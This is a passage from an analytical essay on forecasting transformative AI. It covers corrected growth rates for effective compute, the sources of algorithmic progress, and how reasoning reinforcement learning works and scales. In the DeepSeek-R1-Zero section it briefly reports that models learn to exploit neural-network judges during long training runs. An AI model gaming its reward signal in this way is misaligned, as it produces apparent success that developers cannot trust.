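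Comparing models within one family, as the 2025 paper did for its main estimate, largely avoids the problem but leaves very few models to compare. Tracking the model that used the least compute at each capability level avoids estimating k, but a single unusual model can then determine the trend. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with around five times less compute about a month after Grok 4's release, and extrapolating naively from that gives a gain of more than 200 million times a year. The evidence supports a rate above Cotra's, probably several-fold a year, but not a precise figure.

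### What a faster rate does to the date

In 2025, John Crox compared Tom Davidson's 2023 model with data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model is a descendant of Cotra's that adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Astral Codex Ten, which reports Crox's results and applies them to Cotra as well, says that both forecasters expected effective compute to grow by 3.6x a year, but it grew by 10.7x. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since a base year. Physical compute grew by 3.6x a year, coincidentally the same as the forecast for effective compute, and efficiency grew by 3.0x. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but ignored the growing length of training runs. They also expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. This underestimate of methods accounts for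 about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

A simplified calculation shows the effect on the date. Suppose effective compute starts at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, about the size of GPT-3's training run, and has to reach 10³⁴ FLOP, a round number a little below the medium-horizon median. It must then grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁰, which takes a number of years equal to the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

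| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year it reaches 10³⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6x | 2039 |
| Corrected for physical compute only | 4.7x | 2036 |
| Corrected for algorithmic progress only | 8.3x | 2031 |
| Corrected for both | 10.7x | 2030 |
| Corrected for both, with total algorithmic progress limited to 1,000x | 10.7x, then 3.6x | 2033 or 2034 |

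This calculation leaves out the full model's spending limit. The 2039 run in the first row would cost nearly $4 trillion on Cotra's price trend, far more than the 1% of GDP she allowed, which helps explain why her published median was 2052. The 2030 run would cost less than $100 billion. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but that model includes AI-driven acceleration, so the match does not confirm the simpler calculation.

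The same arithmetic is a reason not to use catch-up rates in Cotra's formula. If methods had improved by 20x a year since 2020 and physical compute by 3.6x, effective compute would have passed 10³⁴ FLOP in 2025, but no transformative model appeared. Scher's data begin in 2023, so he does not claim that the rate has held since 2020. Anyone who uses his figure for the algorithmic-progress term has to assume either that it applies only to recent years or that a transformative model requires well over 10³⁴ FLOP.

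Faster growth also makes the anchors matter less. A tenfold error in the 2020 training requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at 3.6x growth a year, but by only about one year at 10.7x. At the faster rate, a single advance in methods worth ten times more compute also brings the date forward by about a year, unless it makes later methods improve faster too.

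## Whether past breakthroughs are already in the measured trend

Defenders of compute-based forecasts can argue that a sudden gain from a new method is part of the existing trend. The best-known estimates of algorithmic progress cover the years when developers adopted the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all language models now use. If the measured rate already includes a jump that large, a forecaster who adds another jump on top of the trend counts it twice.

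A one-time jump in efficiency raises the yearly rate estimated from a fitted trend. Suppose training methods become 1.3x more efficient every year for ten years, except in year five, when a new design makes them 10x more efficient. An analyst who fits a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency would estimate a gain of 1.7x a year.

| Year | True efficiency | Efficiency on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
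| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 29 | 11 |
| 10 | 106 | 169 |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation, although efficiency did not rise by 1.7x in any single year. The jump would be even harder to see in real data, which are noisier, and because developers adopt a new design at different times. A forecast that extends the line for another ten years already includes one more tenfold jump. It includes slightly more growth than that, because a jump in the middle of the period makes the line steeper than the true average of 1.6x a year.

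### The transformer in the 2024 estimate

The halving time of 8.4 months comes from a similar fit. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, as if each year's better methods gave developers a larger model and more data. The formula has a constant rate of improvement, so it cannot represent a jump. As a check, they let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, and tried cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the 2017 cutoff, but the other cutoffs made little difference. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they had too little data to rule out a smaller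 one.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates the transformer's contribution by adding a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. It reports the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match a new method's improvement. With 103 transformers and 127 other models, the median estimate was 7.2x, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. The paper's trend implies a total gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 20% of that gain, or nearly two years of progress. At the same rate, a new 10x gain would equal about 28 months of progress.

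These results fit the defenders' argument because they describe one large jump within a long run of other improvements. But Ho and colleagues did not identify the other improvements, and no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000x. When they excluded transformers, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as before, but the interval was wide enough to include the possibility of no progress.

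### Testing the innovations one by one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000x efficiency gain. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model to measure its effect. They tried older and newer versions of each component in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

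Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87x, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. The AdamW optimiser, a refinement of SGD, gave a 1.67x gain over plain SGD. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. If each improvement had multiplied the others, the modern transformer would have been 21.7x more efficient than the older baseline design, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Removing one part from a well-matched set lowers efficiency by more than that part adds on its own. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T.

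They then added other papers' estimates for three things they could not easily test: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The total came to about 76x, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

The missing gain might appear only in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one item at a time, and was a leading design for language before the transformer. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

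L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. A larger α means that extra compute lowers the loss faster. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the components that researchers have added since 2017 save roughly the same fraction of compute at any size. The LSTM's curve is flatter, and the transformer's advantage over it more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, this advantage was 7.9x at one level of loss and 29x at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77x.

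The other innovation whose benefit grew with scale was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling after the model DeepMind trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting reduction in compute, which gives almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7x at 10²³. The formula assumes that developers followed the 2020 recipe and then the 2022 one, which is uncertain for many models. Ho and colleagues had also found that the reduction grows with scale, from 1.75x for a model the size of GPT-2 to 4x for one the size of Google's PaLM.

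When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of leading models in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360x.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% | Yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% | Treated as constant |

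Two innovations therefore supply 88% of the gain. The total is still short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, and the paper suggests that better data, smaller innovations or errors in its curves could explain the rest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the paper's experiments, the whole decade of progress might be worth only 20x, less than the 32x Moore's law would give for hardware.

The total depends mostly on the difference between the two values of α. If that difference is 25% larger or smaller, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI objects that the paper is "heroically extrapolating" across about five orders of magnitude of compute. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The two innovations' share of the progress is less uncertain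 than the total, because they accounted for most of it in every variation that Gundlach's team tried.

### Experiments with small GPT-2 models

Researchers at the University of Chicago tested the same idea on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Henry Josephson, also described the work in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. The paper calls an innovation compute-independent if it gives a similar benefit at every scale, and compute-dependent if it does little, or even hurts, in a small model but helps a lot in a large one. The researchers trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and measured how much compute each innovation saved.

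| Innovation | Classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

A figure below 1x means the innovation made training less efficient. Multi-query and sparse attention are versions of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each word to the others, that use fewer computing resources. Both improved with size, as expected, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. The innovations in the "independent" group lost about half their combined benefit when the model doubled in size, which does not fit the label well. The experiment tested only two sizes and stopped training long before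 the models had finished learning, so it shows that gains change with scale but provides little evidence about how they behave in a large model.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) contrasts the 3.5x in the table with gains of 10x to 50x or more from compute-dependent advances, which he thinks account for perhaps 99% of the historical total. Sanderson and colleagues took their range of 20x to 50x for the transformer from the translation results in the original 2017 paper rather than measuring the gain themselves. In those results, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹.

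### What "already counted" depends on

A single multiplier can't describe a gain that grows with scale. Estimates for the transformer range from 7x to 352x, partly because the methods differ and partly because researchers made the comparison at different amounts of compute. The 2024 paper's estimate of 7.2x hardly varies with scale (6.6x at 10²² FLOP and 7.2x at 10²⁵) because its formula lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. Any further growth in the transformer's advantage would have to appear elsewhere in the fit, most likely in the yearly rate.

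Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline matters just as much. They imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new inventions. The series gains about 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant 2x advantage when compared with ordinary transformers.

At 10³⁴ FLOP, near the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the formula for Chinchilla scaling implies a need for about a million times less compute than the 2020 recipe. Nobody would keep using such an inefficient recipe at that scale, so a forecaster can't count the whole reduction as future progress.

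Cotra's base year is 2020, when transformers were already standard, and she based her data requirement on measurements of them. Her 2020 training requirement therefore already includes the switch from LSTMs. A forecaster who measures a rate from 2012 and applies it from 2020 onward counts the gain from that switch twice. Without the switch, the total of 3,360x falls to about 9.5x, most of it from Chinchilla scaling and mixture of experts. Aaron Scher's estimate largely avoids this problem because his data begin in 2023, when nearly all leading models were transformers.

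The original fit may suffer less from this than the argument suggests. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the data after 2018 include models with different amounts of compute in the same year. If later models were no better than earlier ones with equal compute, the fit should in principle show no progress. The commenter adds that compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that the estimate is very noisy. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which α and β change over time, which fitted about as well as the one they chose.

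### Byrnes's account

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts much of the Gundlach paper and draws a sharper conclusion. He thinks the core learning algorithm has improved by perhaps 10x since 2018, not counting the transformer itself and the settings developers use to train it. That is about 30% a year, close to the rate Cotra assumed. He illustrates the rest with a hypothetical in which the transformer is N times more efficient than an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025. Researchers who left the algorithm unchanged would still record an extra tenfold gain because they had trained larger models.

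He attributes other improvements to better data, techniques for handling longer texts, and engineering that makes better use of the hardware. He thinks the engineering gains cannot keep compounding, since a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. He puts reasoning training in a separate category of important changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". On this view, the measured trend includes the transformer but nothing like reasoning training, and the size of past jumps is a poor guide to how a forecaster should treat reasoning training.

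Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that the 600-fold reduction might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has never trained a language model and that he wrote the post quickly.

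Commenters challenged him on two points. One listed 15 techniques in recent models that the Gundlach paper had not tested, including Muon, an optimiser the commenter thought gave about a 2x gain by itself. Hans Gundlach replied that the paper covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023, to match the 2024 estimate it was meant to explain. Another commenter argued that reasoning training can be expressed as an efficiency gain after all, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one that lacks it.

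Byrnes is probably right that the 2024 trend contains no reasoning training, since it covers only pretraining. A forecaster can still convert a reasoning gain into training compute, but needs a separate measurement to do so.

### Whether future jumps will arrive at the same rate

Even if the trend includes the transformer, similar jumps may not keep coming. In the invented example, the fitted line predicts a gain of 15x over the next five years. Five years without a jump would bring 3.7x, while five years with another tenfold jump would bring 29x. The line is a reasonable average if jumps come about once a decade, but it can't predict when the next one will come.

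The real record has very few jumps. If the Gundlach paper is right, two innovations account for most of the progress from 2012 to 2023. Assuming such innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, two in 11 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one every year and a half to one every 45 years. The past rate would be a much better guide to the future if progress had come from hundreds of small innovations. Ho and colleagues say that their results offer limited insight into the future, since researchers may have used up the easy improvements, or may find new ones faster as more people and money enter the field. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale-dependent gains as only weak evidence against inferring future progress from the past.

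Future gains may also depend on continued growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute of notable models grows by 4.1x a year. Cotra's model eventually limits spending to 1% of GDP, after which compute would grow mainly through cheaper chips, at about 1.3x a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept the same relationship to compute, that advantage would then grow by roughly 10% a year instead of 63%. A forecast that makes algorithmic progress depend only on the date would miss this slowdown.

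Finding new jumps may also take a lot of compute, because a method that works best at large scale can look useless in a small test. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford the largest training runs. Davidson suggests that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, and that this may be enough to show which methods improve with scale.

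Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thought better data was a more likely explanation than innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If so, part of the trend could continue even when training runs stop growing, but its rate would depend on the supply of good data rather than on how often there are breakthroughs like the transformer.

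## How reinforcement learning on reasoning produces its gains

In reasoning training, a model produces its own training data. Developers start with a pretrained model, called the base model, and a large set of problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a verifier checks the final answers. The developers then adjust the model's parameters to make correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, and repeat the cycle thousands of times. Nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem or grade its intermediate steps.

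### One update in detail

A common way to calculate the adjustment is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each solution with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model and penalises drift from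 an earlier version.

Every word in a solution gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a mistake that the model later corrected, the update makes that mistake more likely too. This should mostly average out, because useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

A correct solution has more effect when it is rare. If only one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets only +0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts have the same result. Some researchers leave out the division. Without it, the lone success would have an advantage of 0.875, so the model would learn less from problems it can barely solve.

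If all eight solutions fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results when they dropped such groups and stopped training on any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

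Reasoning training therefore works only on problems that the model already solves occasionally. The table, which assumes groups of 16 attempts, shows how quickly the training signal disappears as problems get harder.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% |

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

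OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1. The first detailed public account of large-scale reasoning training was DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it any worked solutions. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and based the reward on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. A program compared maths answers with known ones and ran tests on code. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

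At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. Newer models have scored higher, but these results are still useful because they compare the same base model before and after reinforcement learning.

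The model's solutions also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point began using the word "wait" far more often. Some of the improvement depended on allowing longer solutions. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), and both accuracy and solution length jumped.

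Khatri and colleagues estimate that the training took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training, including on ordinary writing tasks. These made the model much better at following instructions and giving the kinds of answers users prefer. The AIME score rose only slightly, to 79.8%, so reinforcement learning on checkable problems had already produced most of the gain in mathematics.

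### What the base model contributes

R1-Zero started from a model that already solved about one AIME problem in six. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this starting ability to pretraining data that contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's base model may have learned indirectly from stronger models.

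Measuring the contribution of pretraining is difficult with a model of this size, because repeating the whole process many times is too expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right.

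Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it and improved faster. Within the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score by a roughly constant amount, which was larger for models with more pretraining data. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, which they pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

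They also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, the best choice was to use almost all of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieved little with a weak model. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If this holds for frontier models, the benefit of reasoning training grows with scale, as the transformer's does.

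Developers can partly get around a weak starting point. *CoScale-RL* (2026) initially keeps problems that the model cannot solve out of reinforcement learning. It collects more worked solutions to those problems, trains the model to imitate them, and switches to reinforcement learning once the model succeeds often enough. But a person or another model has to supply the solutions.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

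A trained reasoning model can use extra compute at inference by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. Repeated attempts help most when a verifier can pick out a correct one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, 69 attempts give it an even chance of at least one success. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would give a user with a verifier the same chance in one attempt. Without a verifier, the user has to choose among the answers. DeepSeek's method of taking the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

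Accuracy eventually levels off as models reason for longer. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models on five sets of maths and science questions and estimated the compute each model used per question. On GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and the somewhat harder MATH500, the best accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. On AIME 2025 and the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it levelled off only at much higher compute.

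Nearly all the models also used more compute on questions they got wrong than on questions they got right. Prucs and colleagues take this as a sign that long reasoning cannot make up for abilities a model lacks. However, wrong answers may be longer only because harder questions take more work. The flattening also comes from comparing different models that each answered every question once, so it does not show what would happen if one model were given steadily more compute. The largest models tested had only tens of billions of parameters.

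Models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, while still using less compute per question. Cotra's formula leaves out this trade-off between model size and reasoning length.

### Which ingredients existed in 2020

Most of the training method is older than Cotra's report.

| Ingredient | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | 1992 | Make actions that led to a reward more likely |
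| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 2017 | Limits the size of each policy-gradient update |
| Transformer | 2017 | Provides the network design |
| Expert Iteration | Before Cotra's 2020 draft, which cites it | Trains a network to imitate the results of its own search |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | Gets a language model to write out intermediate steps |
| GRPO | 2024 | Simplifies PPO by comparing solutions within a group |

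GRPO was probably not essential to these gains. PPO, which dates from 2017, normally needs another network, often about as large as the main model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, under the same conditions and found only slight differences in the results, so a developer with a good base model could have used PPO.

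Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple technique that did not exist in 2020. A developer gives the model a few examples with written reasoning steps, or adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. The technique showed that pretrained models could already reason in writing to some extent, so reinforcement learning had an existing ability to improve.

The main thing missing in 2020 was probably a base model that solved hard problems often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 11 times as much as GPT-3. It also benefited from four more years of improvements in design and data. Developers also needed large collections of difficult problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek regards such problems, a reliable verifier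 and enough compute as the key to bringing out a pretrained model's reasoning ability.

This supports the view that reasoning training was a 2020 method in Cotra's sense. The argument is weakest on data, because DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from web pages that included the output of earlier models, and nobody had such pages in 2020.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

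Training can improve accuracy and reduce coverage at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

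Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on tests of maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

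Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve almost every AIME problem that its trained version could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it might have written them anyway. They concluded that current reasoning training only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They found that distillation, however, could add ability, since a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested.

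One weakness of this evidence is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rare correct answers and found at least one valid solution for five of the six difficult AIME problems they could judge clearly. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. However, a later paper by Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that the comparison between base and trained models can change if researchers require correct reasoning as well as a correct answer.

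Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In ProRL, a 2025 project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. They used several techniques, including periodic resets, to keep the model from settling on a narrow set of answers. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took 16,000 GPU-hours and produced solution strategies that the base model had not shown.

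Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. The most common result was higher accuracy and lower coverage, especially in maths, which matched the earlier finding. But on BoxNet, a task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in coverage on one programming test.

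For each of 240 questions, they also compared the strategies in 16 solutions from the Qwen model before training and 16 from after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model used 1% of the time would have an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can increase coverage just by making rare strategies more common. Pass@1024 depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts, and a small change in probability can determine whether it solves them within 1,024 attempts.

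Results from the chess experiments are similarly mixed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Overall, accuracy rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. Shen and colleagues found that more pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16 than more reinforcement learning.

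The evidence suggests that reasoning training mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. But all these experiments used models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and they do not rule out that longer training on harder problems could produce new abilities. Greater reliability can also have the same practical effect as a new ability. For example, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

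How far forecasters should expect the gains to go depends on which side of this dispute is right. If reinforcement learning can only make a base model more reliable, the gains from a given base model will run out, and developers will need better pretraining to continue. If it can also build new abilities that the model then uses to learn harder problems, progress depends less on pretraining compute.

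### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They trained mainly on maths problems and tested the models on 1,000 problems from the same collection that they had kept out of training. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is reinforcement-learning compute and R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling, the success rate the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for the paper's preferred method, the model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. So 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute, and any further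 increase can add at most the last 10%.

For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued to 100,000. The results closely followed the fitted curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the curve researchers normally fit to pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would have meant solving every problem.

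The performance ceiling depends on the model, dataset and training method, and developers can raise it. Training with longer solutions or larger batches of problems raised it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but this made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

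Compute-equivalent gains are harder to define when methods have different performance ceilings. If one method levels off at 0.52 and another at 0.61, no amount of extra reinforcement learning with the weaker method will close the gap. To express the improvement as compute, a forecaster has to estimate how much more pretraining would have the same effect.

Newer work suggests that many training runs end before the ceiling becomes visible. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line, on a logarithmic scale of compute, to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths but much less so for programming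 and planning, so a smooth curve on the training subject is weak evidence of how far the gains will spread.

Developers have also increased reinforcement-learning compute much faster than they could increase total training compute. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold rise between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, and a similar one between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Such jumps are possible while reinforcement learning uses a small share of total training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so it could grow about 27-fold, or less than one and a half orders of magnitude, before the two were equal. After that, further tenfold increases would require a much larger total compute budget.

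## Converting a reasoning gain into equivalent training compute

Reasoning training improves a model a great deal but adds little to its training compute, so a forecaster who counts only FLOP will miss most of the improvement. To include it in the algorithmic-progress term, the forecaster needs to convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, and the defenders' case depends on this conversion.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A researcher measures the score of a model trained with compute C, first without the new method and then with it. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute a model without the method would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

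Usually nobody has trained the larger model, so C′ has to come from a curve. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so researchers often fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the logarithm of training compute. They fit it to models from one family, whose methods are similar. If p is the share of questions a model answers correctly, a simple version is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b·log₁₀(C)

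The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at a score of 50%. The slope b is the amount by which the log-odds rise with each tenfold increase in compute. If the original model lies on the curve, then

gain = 10^((log-odds after − log-odds before) ÷ b)

### How much depends on the slope

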